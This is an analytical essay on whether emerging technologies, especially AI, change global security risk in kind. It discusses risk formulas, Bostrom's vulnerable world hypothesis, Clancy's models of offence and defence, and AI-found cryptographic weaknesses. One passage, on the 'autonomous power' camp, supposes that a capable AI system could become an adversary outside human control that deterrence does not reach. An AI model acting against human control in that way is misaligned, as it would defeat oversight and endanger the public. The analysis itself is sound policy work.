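# Whether emerging technologies change the nature of global security risk

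## What it would mean for security risk to change in kind

Global security risk is the chance that war, deliberate attack or the misuse of powerful tools will cause harm across countries. Artificial intelligence (AI), biotechnology, cyber tools and sensors have all advanced quickly in recent years, and analysts disagree about how this has changed that risk. Some hold that the world has entered a new threat regime, meaning a lasting change in who can do mass harm, by what means, and what holds them back. Others see larger or faster versions of dangers that governments already know how to handle. The first view is sometimes described as a phase change, a term from physics for shifts such as water boiling into steam. On this view, gradual advances in technology can lead to an abrupt change in risk, after which existing safeguards no longer work.

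A British example from November 2026 illustrates the milder view. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reported that the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government agency that helps British organisations defend their computers, had seen a marked rise since September in attacks that used AI. Yet the agency found nothing new in the weaknesses the attackers exploited, and it did not think AI had made established security practice obsolete. Attacks had become faster, cheaper and more persistent. Organisations that did the basics, such as installing software updates promptly, were still doing the right things, but they had less room for error.

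Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) worry about a different sort of attack in *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI*, a paper from Los Alamos National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory. In one such attack, someone would release a biological agent with a long latency, so that people carried it well before they fell ill. The satellites that detect missile launches and the forensic laboratories that can trace nuclear material would not reveal who released it. There would be nobody to retaliate against, so more money for the retaliatory force would buy no protection. Hospitals and vaccines could still limit the deaths.

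### Threat, vulnerability and consequence

Officials usually break risk into three parts. DHS (2010), the US Department of Homeland Security, defines them in its risk lexicon in a way that permits calculation. Threat is the likelihood that an adversary attempts an attack, which depends on both intent and capability. Vulnerability is the likelihood that the attack succeeds if someone attempts it. Consequence is the effect, in lives, money or some other measure. The same three parts sit at the centre of the research on terrorism, according to the Combating Terrorism Center's *Danger Zone*, a review of more than 60 works from the US military academy at West Point. A training page from the American disaster agency, FEMA's *Definition of Risk*, gives the common way of combining them:

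Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence

Suppose that the chance of an attempted attack is 10% a year, that one attempt in five succeeds, and that each success kills 1,000 people. The expected loss is 0.1 × 0.2 × 1,000, or 20 deaths a year. Doubling any one of these three factors raises it to 40. Such an increase, however steep, by itself changes only the amount of risk. The defender still has the same three factors to reduce and needs more of whatever worked before. *Converging Risks* (2026), a report by the Federation of American Scientists, gives polio as an example of successful risk reduction. Vaccination made people less susceptible and the virus less common, and the risk fell steeply although the virus survived.

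An important change in risk can also leave the expected number of deaths the same. A 2% yearly chance of 1,000 deaths and a one-in-50,000 yearly chance of a million deaths both come to 20 expected deaths a year. But a country can lose a thousand people and carry on much as before, while a million deaths might break the institutions that would have to run the recovery.

The formula comes from the study of natural hazards, and the National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) traces it to nineteenth-century flood forecasting on the Thames. For a river, the threat is how often the water reaches a given flow, the vulnerability is the chance that the levee fails at that flow, and the consequence is the damage on the flood plain. Terrorism differs because terrorists study their targets. The three factors therefore depend on one another,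 and a defender's choice about one affects the others. So the Council judged that the three factors are a sound way to think about risk, but that multiplying them is an inadequate way to calculate terrorism risk.

The error can be large. Suppose a guard watches a warehouse on half the nights of the year, picked at random, and always stops a break-in. Vulnerability averages 50%, and a burglar who tries ten nights at random gets in about five times, as the formula predicts. A burglar who first checks that the guard is away gets in all ten times, even though the number of attempts and the average vulnerability are the same. Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”*, warned that limitations in methods built on the formula can misdirect spending on protection against terrorists. DHS recognises part of this problem, which it calls threat shifting. If one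 government building is surrounded by barriers, for example, an attacker may choose its neighbour. Multiplying the factors is therefore safe only while the relations between them stay the same. A technology that changed those relations would have an effect the formula cannot capture, even if each factor alone looked much the same.

Four more terms recur in the debate. Deterrence means preventing an attack by making the attacker expect either unacceptable retaliation, as with nuclear weapons, or failure, as with fences and checkpoints. Attribution means establishing who carried out an attack, and deterrence by retaliation depends on it. The offence-defence balance is how easy it is to attack compared with how easy it is to defend. A non-state actor is a person or group, such as a terrorist organisation or criminal gang, that does not act as a government. It often has no territory or capital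 city to threaten in retaliation.

### Four claims that often travel together

People who say that technology has transformed security may mean any of these:

- Risk is higher than it was.
- A new weapon exists.
- The process that generates catastrophes has changed.
- The strategies that used to protect people no longer work.

Risk can rise even if nothing else on the list is true. The NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) predicts that AI will increase the speed, scale and efficiency of hostile actors but will probably not change their goals. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that the agency's chief executive, Richard Horne, warned of an unprecedented rise in incidents, "not because AI has invented new ways to attack us" but because long-tolerated flaws had become easy to find and exploit in bulk.

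A new weapon does not necessarily raise the risk. In *Confronting Emerging Security Challenges*, Walsh distinguishes a scientific breakthrough from a threat, which it becomes only when a particular state or group can use it against something that others want to protect. A result that nobody outside the laboratory can reproduce is far from meeting that condition.

The river example also helps explain the claim about process. A wet decade brings more floods even if the climate hasn't changed, but paving the fields upstream changes how rain turns into floods, which makes the old records misleading. Statisticians call a process stationary when its underlying probabilities stay the same, however much the results vary. The National Research Council lists upstream development and climate change among the things that can make a river's behaviour nonstationary. Similarly, the record of past wars and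 attacks is a good guide to the future only if the process that produced it has not changed. At first, a run of bad years looks much the same whether or not the process has changed, so a claim that it has changed needs a long series of data or a convincing mechanism, and preferably both.

A security strategy can stop working even when no new weapon has appeared, much as an antibiotic stops working against resistant bacteria that cause the same disease as before. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological dangers, argues that emerging technologies are outpacing frameworks that governments built for fewer actors and slower change, and are weakening assumptions about deterrence and arms control. Rickli and Vllasi (2025), in *The Weaponization of Emerging Technologies and Their Impact on Global Risk*, call traditional state-centred frameworks inadequate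 now that non-state actors are gaining powerful technologies. But a framework can be inadequate because it needs more staff and a wider remit or because its basic logic has stopped working, and only the second would be a change in kind.

Two NCSC posts published a week apart show how easily the claims can be confused. *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026) appeared in late November, and *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) followed on 1 December. Both can be true, even if the headlines suggest a change of mind. A step change in what AI can do is close to the claim that a new weapon exists, while the familiarity of the weaknesses bears on whether the old defences still work.

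Someone who believes in continuity can accept that risk is higher and that new weapons exist, since both have been true many times before. The dispute is over whether the process that produces catastrophes has changed and whether the strategies for managing risk have failed. If the process has changed, the historical record is a much less reliable guide to how often catastrophes happen. If the strategies have failed, spending more on them is wasteful, and governments need new ones. Evidence for one of these claims is not necessarily evidence for the other. For example, a town that paves its fields changes how floods arise, but its levee may still be high enough. People who describe a phase change in the full sense are making both claims, and also claiming that the shift was abrupt.

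### Five tests

The tests that follow give an observer something to check.

Security risk could change in kind if the ability to cause mass harm spread from a few people to the general public. When only a few people have that ability, choosing them carefully can protect everyone else. Once the means are publicly available, choosing carefully no longer works, even if the targets and their defences have not changed.

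The damage one act can do depends partly on where it happens. A dropped match may burn down a detached house, but in a terrace of timber houses the same match may burn down the whole street.

The risk of being identified and punished helps restrain actors. A speed camera slows drivers because their number plates allow them to be fined, so a driver who covers the plate has less reason to slow down. But conscience, cost and fear of failure also restrain people, so removing one restraint does not necessarily leave them unrestrained.

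A safeguard can become useless when defenders have less time to act. A bank may have days to stop a fraudulent cheque, which is long enough for a clerk to phone the customer and check. It may have only seconds to stop an instant transfer, so the call would come too late.

Two harms may differ in kind if one can be undone and the other can't. For example, a glazier can replace a broken window in an afternoon, but nobody can recall a private photograph once strangers have copied it.

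Each of the five tests is whether a particular safeguard has stopped working. A bank that has four days instead of five has less time, but it still has its clerk as a safeguard. There is no set number of tests that must come out positive before the threat regime counts as new. A large change on one test might be enough if it disabled the main safeguard, while small changes on all five might not be.

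### The shifts that analysts cite

The most often cited change is easier access to destructive means, which directly affects who can cause mass harm. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that the spread of capable AI hackers and virologists would make it easier for rogue actors to cause catastrophe. Generous and colleagues share this concern, but conceded in November 2025 that AI did not yet appear to let individuals or small groups seriously threaten the survival of society. They added that this might reflect only the current state of the technology.

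Faster science is the shift with the most quantitative evidence. Between 1994 and 2016, in a recurring competition to predict the shapes of proteins, accuracy on the most complex ones rose from about 14% to 32%. Generous and colleagues calculate that, at that pace, predictions would not have reached the accuracy of the AI system AlphaFold until the 2070s. They add that AI found nearly 400,000 new stable inorganic compounds, whereas older methods had found about 2,500 a year. However, extending a straight line from a slow period will make almost any breakthrough look like a leap of decades. The figures also don't show who gains, since the shape of a protein is as useful to a vaccine designer as to an attacker. They do support a narrower point, that long-term military planning has become riskier, because missile and submarine programmes run for decades on estimates of what science will offer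 an adversary, and those estimates are now much less reliable.

Attacks at machine speed give defenders less time. The Federation of American Scientists expects AI to shorten the time people have to interpret events, deliberate and respond, above all in military command, cyber operations and the protection of critical infrastructure. Attackers are also less restrained when they are harder to identify, whether because the weapon leaves few traces or because they use AI to flood the public with false accounts of who was responsible. And a single act can have larger effects when systems are more densely connected. In 2017, the malware NotPetya spread automatically from system to system and caused disruption far beyond its original target.

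The last shift usually listed is AI systems acting on their own, though analysts disagree about whether it belongs on the list. The Federation of American Scientists describes a "normal technology" camp, which holds that the threat always comes from people, whom AI may help, and an "autonomous power" camp, which holds that a sufficiently capable system could itself become the adversary. If the second camp is right, an AI system could itself cause mass harm, a possibility that security doctrine has never had to cover. Deterrence depends on an adversary perceiving a threat, weighing the consequences and changing its behaviour, and an AI system outside human control might do none of this.

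### The main answers

Some analysts think the decisive change is in who can kill on a mass scale. They argue that once thousands of people can do what used to take a state, deterring a handful of governments is no longer enough. The philosopher Nick Bostrom generalised this worry in his vulnerable world hypothesis, which holds that some level of technology makes the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless policing or global governance grows much stronger.

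Others worry more about states, and about technology advancing faster than defence and deterrence can adapt. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the AI company OpenAI, describes a scenario in which undersea sensing advances ten times faster from 2030. America's new missile submarines, which depend on being hard to find, would then face detection methods that would otherwise have arrived only after their planned lifetime, and would face them before the last submarine had first deployed.

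Security risk could also change in kind without any single invention marking the change. As threshold models describe, gradual changes can add up to a sudden one. Each step before the threshold would then look like more of the same, so the fact that the latest step changed little would be weak evidence that the next one will too.

Defenders of continuity argue that the effects of new tools still depend on familiar motives, existing weaknesses and slow human organisations, and that societies have adapted to alarming inventions before. They can accept that technology sometimes changes the nature of risk, with the nuclear revolution after 1945 as the usual candidate, and still deny that emerging technologies are bringing a comparable change.

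Another view is that attackers have gained a real but temporary lead, because they can adopt a new tool sooner than defenders can repair everything it exposes. This view could draw on Horne's remarks, reported by Martin, that AI helps attackers find old flaws and also helps software makers find and fix them, hundreds in a single update.

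## The case that small groups are gaining the power to kill on a mass scale

In the twentieth century, killing on the scale of a war generally took the resources of a state. Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, argued in the *Wired* essay *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000) that this was about to change. He pointed out that nuclear weapons had required raw materials that almost nobody could obtain and information that governments guarded closely, and that chemical and biological programmes had tended to need large-scale work. He expected that genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics would require only knowledge, without big facilities or rare materials, and he called the result "knowledge-enabled mass destruction". He was equally worried about self-replication, because an engineered organism, unlike a bomb, can copy itself, so the harm no longer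 depends on how much of it the attacker can make.

Martin Rees, Britain's Astronomer Royal, discussed this danger in *Our Final Century* (2003), where he put the odds that present civilisation would survive to 2100 at no better than even. In January 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, warned that AI could make such killing easier. In a passage quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he says attacks probably won't follow as soon as the ability becomes widespread, but he sees a serious risk that, over a few years and among millions of people with that ability, someone will carry out a major biological attack, with casualties possibly in the millions.

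### Easy nukes

The fullest version of the argument is in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019), which starts from the luck that nuclear weapons are hard to build. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, but building a bomb from that idea turned out to take several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both very hard to produce. Bostrom asks what would have happened if it had taken only a battery, a metal object and some glass.

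Szilard could not have kept the secret for long. To persuade other physicists to stop publishing, he would have had to tell them why, which would have spread the idea, and someone else would have discovered it anyway as physics advanced. A government that believed him might have closed every physics department, but the displaced physicists would have tried to guess the reason. Removing the materials would have been no easier, since glass and metal are everywhere. Before long, people would have begun destroying cities out of hatred, for ransom or just to see what happened. In the optimistic version, the authorities use informants, raid houses and execute people on the spot for possessing banned materials, and people abandon the cities. In the pessimistic version, society breaks into factions that wage nuclear civil wars until nobody can build another bomb.

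Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey, meaning moderately harmful or mixed in their effects. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody knew before 1933 that nuclear weapons would be difficult to make, so their difficulty is little evidence that the next dangerous technology will be difficult to make too.

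### The vulnerable world hypothesis

On this hypothesis, a world that keeps developing technology is likely to escape devastation only if it moves far enough out of what Bostrom calls the semi-anarchic default condition. That condition has three features:

- States cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to do something that more than 99% of the population strongly opposes.
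- The world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems when vital national interests are at stake.
- Motives vary widely. Many actors want money, power or comfort, and a few, the "apocalyptic residual", would act in ways that destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves.

Bostrom also defines devastation, as an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population or a fall of more than 50% in world GDP that lasts over a decade. Today, 15% of the population would be about 1.2 billion people, more than double the share killed by both world wars and the 1918 influenza combined. The Great Depression cut world output by an estimated 15% or less. Bostrom set the threshold below extinction because he wanted a harm just bad enough that people who distrust surveillance or world government might accept more of either to prevent it.

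He calls the hypothesis an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. Even if the hypothesis is true, catastrophe isn't inevitable, because a vulnerability can end once affordable protection becomes available.

Small groups are only one of the ways in which a world could be vulnerable:

- **Type 1, "easy nukes".** A technology is so destructive and so easy to use that the apocalyptic residual makes devastation extremely likely.
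- **Type 2a, "safe first strike".** Powerful actors, usually states, can devastate civilisation and have an incentive to do it.
- **Type 2b, "worse global warming".** A great many ordinary actors each gain from doing something slightly harmful, and the harms add up to devastation.
- **Type 0, "surprising strangelets".** A technology carries a hidden risk, and people who believe its benefits outweigh its costs cause a catastrophe by accident. The name comes from a scenario in which a physics experiment converts the planet into an exotic form of matter.

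Within Type 1, the more destructive a weapon is, the harder it can be to make and still count as a vulnerability. Bostrom doubts that it would count as one if five semi-skilled people needed a year to build a single bulky nuclear device of a few kilotons, since most cities would probably survive. But if the same five people could spend that year making a pathogen that killed billions after a single release, he thinks civilisation would probably last only a few years. Joy's point about replication matters here because a weapon that spreads by itself can endanger the world even if it is fairly hard to make.

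### The arithmetic of capable and willing people

Suppose, for illustration, that each year one in a million people with the means to commit mass murder attempts it. If 1,000 people have the means, the expected rate is one attempt every thousand years. If 10 million people have them, the rate rises to ten a year, even though nobody's motives have changed.

But the job of preventing an attack has changed. A government can vet a thousand people, guard the buildings where they work and draw up a short list of suspects if something goes wrong. Among ten million people, roughly the population of Sweden, the ten who will act this year may look much like everyone else. To get back to one unstopped attempt in a thousand years, the police would have to stop 9,999 of every 10,000 attempts. Harsher sentences wouldn't help much, because existing penalties have already failed to deter the one person in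 a million who would act. This would be a change in kind by the first of the five tests, who can cause mass harm.

The result depends on the one-in-a-million rate, which nobody has measured. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million, or over 8,000 people worldwide, could not be deterred from mass destruction. A few hundred might be enough to ruin civilisation in the easy-nukes case. If the yearly rate among capable people were one in a billion instead, 10 million of them would make one attempt a century.

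Bostrom expects that halving the residual, the people willing to cause mass destruction, would cut Type-1 risk by only about 5% or 10%, because nobody knows how destructive the technology would be. It might let an average person kill a million people, ten million, or everyone alive, so the number of attackers needed for devastation could lie anywhere across several powers of ten. Halving the number of willing people is a shift of only 0.3 of a power of ten on that scale. That is a tenth of the scale if it covers three powers of ten, and a twentieth if it covers six.

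### How far the premises hold

The multiplication assumes that murderous people are as common among the capable as among everyone else. Joy remarked that the world was lucky that Theodore Kaczynski, whose bombs killed three people over 17 years, was a mathematician and not a molecular biologist. Kaczynski is evidence that a talented person can also be murderous. Still, long scientific training may deter or weed out many of the people who would misuse it. If trained biologists were one-tenth as likely as the average person to attempt mass murder, 10 million of them would make one attempt a year instead of ten.

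Amodei fears that AI would remove this protection. In the passage that Axios quotes, he suggests that disturbed and unskilled people might gain the most from tools that make killing easier. If so, both numbers in the calculation would rise, because more people would be capable of mass killing and the newcomers would be more dangerous on average than the experts who already were. This mechanism is plausible, but no measured rate supports it so far.

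The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo and the terrorist network al-Qaeda both sought nuclear and biological weapons, and Bostrom thinks they would probably have used them. Both had money and committed members, but neither managed to kill on a mass scale with such weapons. Matt Clancy's *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (2024) draws on a 2014 book by Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley to explain part of the difficulty. A main obstacle to nuclear terrorism has been getting the materials, whereas for biological weapons it has been doing the research. AI seems more likely to help with skill than with materials, although it is unclear how far a chatbot can replace tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing. Laboratory studies provide more direct evidence on this than arguments from first principles.

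A low success rate is less reassuring for some weapons than for others. If one attempt in a hundred succeeds, ten attempts a year produce about one success a decade. Losing a city each decade would be terrible, but most cities would survive for a long time. A pathogen capable of killing billions could do so the first time an attack succeeded.

Attempts would also influence one another. Bostrom expects that after one such attack the idea would be in everybody's head, which would make imitation more likely. An average of ten attempts a year might then mean decades of quiet followed by hundreds of attempts in a short time. Quiet years would therefore be weak evidence of safety, and hospitals that could cope with one attack might be overwhelmed by twenty. But the first attack would also push governments to restrict materials and make neighbours quicker to report what they saw, which could lower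 the rate of attempts. Attacks that need a team would be harder to organise, because five people who are each one in a million would have to find one another without alerting anyone else.

The premise most in doubt is that access is spreading. In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a 2018 blog post, the economist Robin Hanson challenged claims from people in the technology world that small groups could do ever more damage with guns, bombs, poisons, germs or hacking. He had yet to see a data series that showed such a trend for any of them. He quotes the writer Kevin Kelly, who held that a person working alone can kill no more people now than 2,000 years ago. He also quotes the researcher Anders Sandberg, who had plotted an index of how lethal weapons are in theory. The index rose sharply until the hydrogen bomb, but an AK-47 rifle and a nuclear weapon were about equally lethal per dollar, and the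 heavier weapons needed large support teams. Sandberg found no strong trend in the damage that small actors can do.

This counts against Joy, who wrote in 2000 that the new dangers were already widely within the reach of individuals. Twenty-five years later, Generous and colleagues at Los Alamos still conceded that AI did not yet appear to let small groups threaten the survival of society. The historical record counts less against Bostrom, because his hypothesis concerns a technology that somebody might invent at any time. A flat line is compatible with that hypothesis however long it lasts, so the record can do little to refute him, and anyone who says that the change is happening now needs other evidence.

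Bostrom also allows that access might widen slowly. A black-ball technology could at first need special equipment and training, so for several years only the staff of certain laboratories might be able to use it. Screening those people would reduce the risk while governments prepared a more lasting response.

### Who gets new technology first

Even if dangerous abilities reach small groups, large ones may already have had them for years. Clancy, a research fellow at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy when he wrote his report, argues that new technology is expensive at first and gets cheaper later. The American atomic bomb project used about one in every thousand of the country's workers at its peak, and no non-state actor has ever built a nuclear weapon. People who want to start a plague have to recruit in secret, from specialists who would mostly refuse, while those who want to stop one can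 advertise for staff, raise money openly and ask experts around the world to check their work. Because few people want mass murder, large groups will tend to be on the defending side. They can also respond quickly, as in 2020, when about one in every 20 to 25 scientific papers related to Covid-19, which was absent from the literature the year before.

Clancy turns this into a small model. The stock of technological capabilities grows by a fraction g each year. A share s of them is defensive and a share o is offensive. Large organisations can use each one at once, small groups get it T years later, and only small groups attack. Then:

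Defensive ÷ offensive capabilities = (s/o) × (1 + g)^T

The ratio of defensive to offensive capabilities rises with the growth rate, g, so faster science widens the defenders' lead, even if most discoveries are more useful for attack. If equal shares of discoveries favour attack and defence, growth of 5% a year and a delay of 20 years produce about 2.65 defensive capabilities for each offensive one.

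AI may shorten the wait. Suppose that it gives small groups a fraction x of the capabilities that only large organisations would otherwise have. The ratio becomes:

(s/o) ÷ [(1 − x)/(1 + g)^T + x]

(The printed formula ends in 1, but the algebra gives x.) If x is one half, the 2.65 in the example drops to about 1.45, and faster science cannot raise it above 2. If x is 1, the lead disappears. The reply is therefore strongest if AI changes little about who can do what, which is the point in dispute.

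Counting capabilities also leaves out how much each one matters and how quickly it reaches people. A hundred useful inventions don't make up for one pathogen that they fail to stop. Clancy himself assumes in his main model that the benefits of a new technology take about 54 years to spread around the world, while an engineered pandemic could plausibly spread that far in weeks or months.

In the main model, Clancy tests whether people would be better off if science paused for a year. He assumes that around 2038 advances in biology start a "time of perils", in which the yearly risk of dying in a man-made pandemic jumps and then stays high. A pause would delay this by a year. After 74 years, it would also leave everyone about 0.25% poorer from then on and set health progress back by about seven months. These losses arrive late because discoveries take about 20 years to become technology, which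 then takes time to spread. Clancy also assumes a 2% chance each year that the world changes so much that past trends no longer help predict the future, so the model gives less weight to distant years.

For the size of the danger he turned to a forecasting tournament. Superforecasters, who are generalists with a good record on short-term questions, debated the risks with specialists, including 14 in biosecurity, and Clancy worked out what each group's answers implied. These are the results in the version of his model that he prefers:

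| | Superforecasters | Biosecurity specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Extra yearly risk of death in the time of perils | 0.0021% | 0.0385% |
| Good done by $1 of science, compared with giving $1 to someone who earns $50,000 a year | 68 times | 48 times |
| Yearly risk of extinction in the time of perils | 0.00016% | 0.02286% |
| How much the long-run future must be worth for a pause to be better, in years of present world welfare | about 19,000 | about 95 |

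Without a time of perils, the multiple in the second row would be 69. Judged by deaths alone, a pause would be worthwhile only if the extra yearly risk exceeded about 0.13%, more than three times the specialists' figure. Science could therefore do more good than harm even if small groups gained the power to kill on a large scale and used it to kill many people.

Counting the risk of extinction changes the answer. On the specialists' estimates, anyone who values humanity's future at more than about a century of present welfare should prefer the pause, while on the superforecasters' estimates the future has to be worth two hundred times as much. Clancy thinks there is about a three in four chance that the superforecasters are right. One of his reasons is that expert forecasts of biological attacks by non-state groups between 2013 and 2022 added up to between 1.2 and 5.4 attacks, and there was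 apparently one. He admits that this is limited evidence. The tournament forecasts also predate the AI systems now in use, which is a reason not to rely too heavily on the lower risk estimates. Overall, he puts the chance that faster science is not worth the extinction risk at about 6%, and recommends working on faster science and on safety as separate goals.

### The price of prevention

Joy wanted people to give up the most dangerous lines of research. He cited as a precedent the American decision to abandon biological weapons, which would have taken enormous effort to create but which others could then have copied easily. He accepted that checking compliance would mean inspecting companies and online activity, which would reduce privacy. Bostrom thinks that halting technology in general is hopeless and that secrecy is at best a stopgap. For Type-1 vulnerabilities, the remaining option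 is to catch people before they act, which may mean watching everyone.

In the system he describes, everybody wears a "freedom tag" round the neck, a name he chose for its Orwellian ring. Its cameras and microphones stream to AI software, which passes anything suspicious to human officers, who can question the wearer or send the police. He calculates that the system would cost around $140 per person per year, or less than 1% of world GDP.

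Bostrom raises many of the objections himself. A despot could use mass surveillance to crush opposition, and an intolerant majority could use it against anyone who lived differently. People who knew that everything was recorded might stop saying anything unusual. Hanson criticizes Bostrom for saying almost nothing about the drawbacks of stronger government because they are well known. He argues that a paper looking for unfamiliar advantages should look for unfamiliar dangers too. Hanson also worries that extreme and unlikely scenarios are a poor basis for policy, since equally extreme ones may support the opposite policy.

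Identifying plotters in advance would also require a very accurate system. Bostrom suggests that after the loss of a few great cities, the public would probably support locking up a hundred innocent people for every plotter. If ten of the 10 million capable people in the earlier example were plotters, a system that wrongly flagged 1% of the innocent would pick out about 100,000 of them, or 10,000 for each plotter. To get down to a hundred for each plotter, it could wrongly flag only one innocent person in 10,000.

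Cheap vaccines or good masks could also protect people against an engineered virus, without anyone being watched. A fair reply, though partly a matter of definition, is that if such defences would prevent devastation by default, the virus isn't a Type-1 vulnerability. But the case for surveillance then depends on there being some technology against which ordinary defences fail.

Bostrom argues for acting early mainly because a reliable surveillance system would take years to build, while a dangerous discovery might leave only hours or days to respond. A laboratory might publish a result one week, and a blogger might explain how anyone could use it to kill the next week. He therefore considers building a system in advance and keeping it largely on standby. He concedes that this would make oppression more likely, and quotes the writer Julian Sanchez's warning that such a system would be hard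 to dismantle and too tempting to misuse. To lower the risk, he proposes "structured transparency", in which several independent bodies must agree before the system can operate and officials see only the information they need. He adds that building a system carefully in calm times might prevent a government from building a harsher one in a panic.

Bostrom concludes, more modestly than his critics sometimes suggest, that the hypothesis gives a reason for more surveillance and stronger global governance, though other reasons may outweigh it. The strength of that reason depends on how likely the hypothesis is. He would begin with background checks in some laboratories, stricter checks on customers who buy biological supplies, and a few closely monitored companies that make DNA to order, so that people do not need their own machines. These measures work as long as the dangerous steps pass through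 a small number of laboratories and suppliers, but they would not help if anyone could make a weapon from a battery and a window pane.

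## The case that technology is outrunning defence and deterrence

Governments also have reason to worry about one another, because a rival may discover something their defences were not designed to stop. Generous and colleagues argue that defence planning has relied on a country's weapons development keeping pace with science, since scientific advances affect what an enemy might be able to do by the time those weapons enter service. They expect AI to speed up science far more than it speeds up weapons programmes.

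Weapons programmes are slow. In 2020, American shipyards formally began building the first Columbia-class submarine, which will carry nuclear missiles. They are due to finish it in 2031, and the navy plans to use the class until late in the century. Even a modest change to a nuclear warhead typically takes a decade.

Generous and colleagues use weather forecasting, along with protein shapes and new materials, to show how badly planners can misjudge the pace of science. The developers of FourCastNet, an AI weather model, report that it runs 45,000 times faster than traditional simulations. If computers had only kept doubling in speed every 18 months, that gain would not have come until 2045. Weather forecasting is relevant to security because the simulations behind modern weapons pose a similar problem. But nobody has data on an unbuilt weapon comparable to the decades of weather records that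 a weather model can learn from.

Pruet and colleagues at OpenAI express the same worry through their submarine scenario. Ten years of tenfold progress from 2030 would equal a century at the old pace. In 2040 the navy would face what it had expected in 2130, about fifty years after the Columbia class retires. (The two papers are not independent of each other, since Jason Pruet is an author of both.)

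The factor of ten is a demanding assumption. Suppose that a new sensor takes ten years to develop, half for theory and design and half for building prototypes and testing them at sea. If AI makes only the theory and design ten times faster, the job takes five and a half years, so progress is less than twice as fast. A tenfold gain overall would also require much faster construction and sea trials. But even the smaller gain would be bad for a fleet that has to last until about 2080, because by then science would be roughly forty years ahead of the plan.

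### The price of an idea

Trying ten thousand solutions to a hard scientific problem used to be almost always too expensive. Generous and colleagues think AI has changed this for problems that take great expertise to solve but whose answers are easy to check. For example, finding the prime factors of a very large number may be practically impossible, but a laptop can instantly multiply two proposed factors to check them. Some widely used encryption depends on that difference in difficulty.

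They imagine half a dozen mathematicians, each paid $20,000 a month, looking for a better way to factor numbers. A very efficient team might produce one promising idea a year, at a cost of about a million dollars, and that idea would still probably fail. By their estimate, AI agents can generate and test a thousand new factoring algorithms within minutes for a few hundred dollars, or about 30 cents each. At these prices, an AI-generated algorithm is worth paying for even if it is three million times less likely to succeed than the mathematicians' idea.

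The cost of checking matters as much as the cost of ideas:

Cost per success = (cost of producing an attempt + cost of checking it) ÷ chance that it works

If one attempt in a million works, and producing and checking each one costs 30 cents, a success costs $300,000. If an expert has to spend an hour on each attempt, at $100 an hour, a success costs about $100 million. If each attempt needs a $10,000 experiment, a success costs $10 billion, and producing ideas cheaply makes almost no difference to the total.

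Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes two results from an AI model, Claude Mythos Preview, that each cost roughly $100,000 in model use. One was an attack on HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures, which computers use to prove who sent a message. HAWK had survived two years of expert review. The model took about 60 hours to find, develop and verify the attack, which cut the work of breaking HAWK's smallest version from 2^64 steps to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. The person supervising the model was not an expert in that branch of cryptography.

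The other result concerned a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. The model made the best known attack on this version 200 to 800 times faster, although the attack remains wholly impractical and does not affect the full cipher. The improvement took a week to find, and two researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct.

The $100,000 is far more than 30 cents, but it paid for a success, while the mathematicians' million dollars paid for only a promising idea. The $100,000 excludes the researchers' salaries and any failed projects. The month of checking is a more important qualification. Generous and colleagues expect AI to overturn old rules, including the rule that a paper takes longer to write than to read. AI has already overturned that rule in the AES case, and Anthropic expects human checkers to become a bottleneck in cryptography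 research.

Some AI results in pure mathematics are much easier to check than others. OpenAI researchers used a model to settle the unit distance conjecture, about how many pairs of points on a plane can lie exactly one unit apart, and other mathematicians had to work through the proof. An Anthropic model settled the Jacobian conjecture, about when certain systems of equations can be reversed, by finding a counterexample. The mathematician Terence Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify.

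### Weaknesses in working codes

HAWK was only a candidate, and nobody was relying on it. In December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that already protects the internet. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. The companies said there was no immediate threat to the public, and they did not publish their methods.

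Three days earlier the National Security Agency (NSA), the American codes and codebreaking agency, had urged operators of national security systems to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, newer codes meant to withstand quantum computers. Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, quotes Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, who had received a briefing. Prince warned people to assume that the problem affects anything that uses RSA, the system that depends on factoring, or elliptic curves. Together, these protect a large part of the world's internet traffic.

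Generous and colleagues had named codebreaking as a candidate for cheap machine search only 13 months earlier. This supports their argument, though the secrecy makes it hard to say how strongly. Cutting the time an attack takes from a billion years to a million would be a mathematical discovery but not a practical threat, whereas cutting it to an afternoon would be an emergency. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that American officials said the advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" but also asked industry to upgrade quickly.

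Defenders have been able to bring forward their deadlines for adopting the new codes. An executive order earlier in 2026 had already moved the federal deadline from 2035 to 2030, and Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027. This is possible because the replacements already exist. The American standards agency announced a competition to develop them in 2015, as a precaution against quantum computers. If the same weaknesses had come to light that year, defenders would have had no agreed standard to move to. The December findings are therefore weaker evidence that defenders can keep up than the new deadlines suggest, because preparing for a different threat had given them an eleven-year start.

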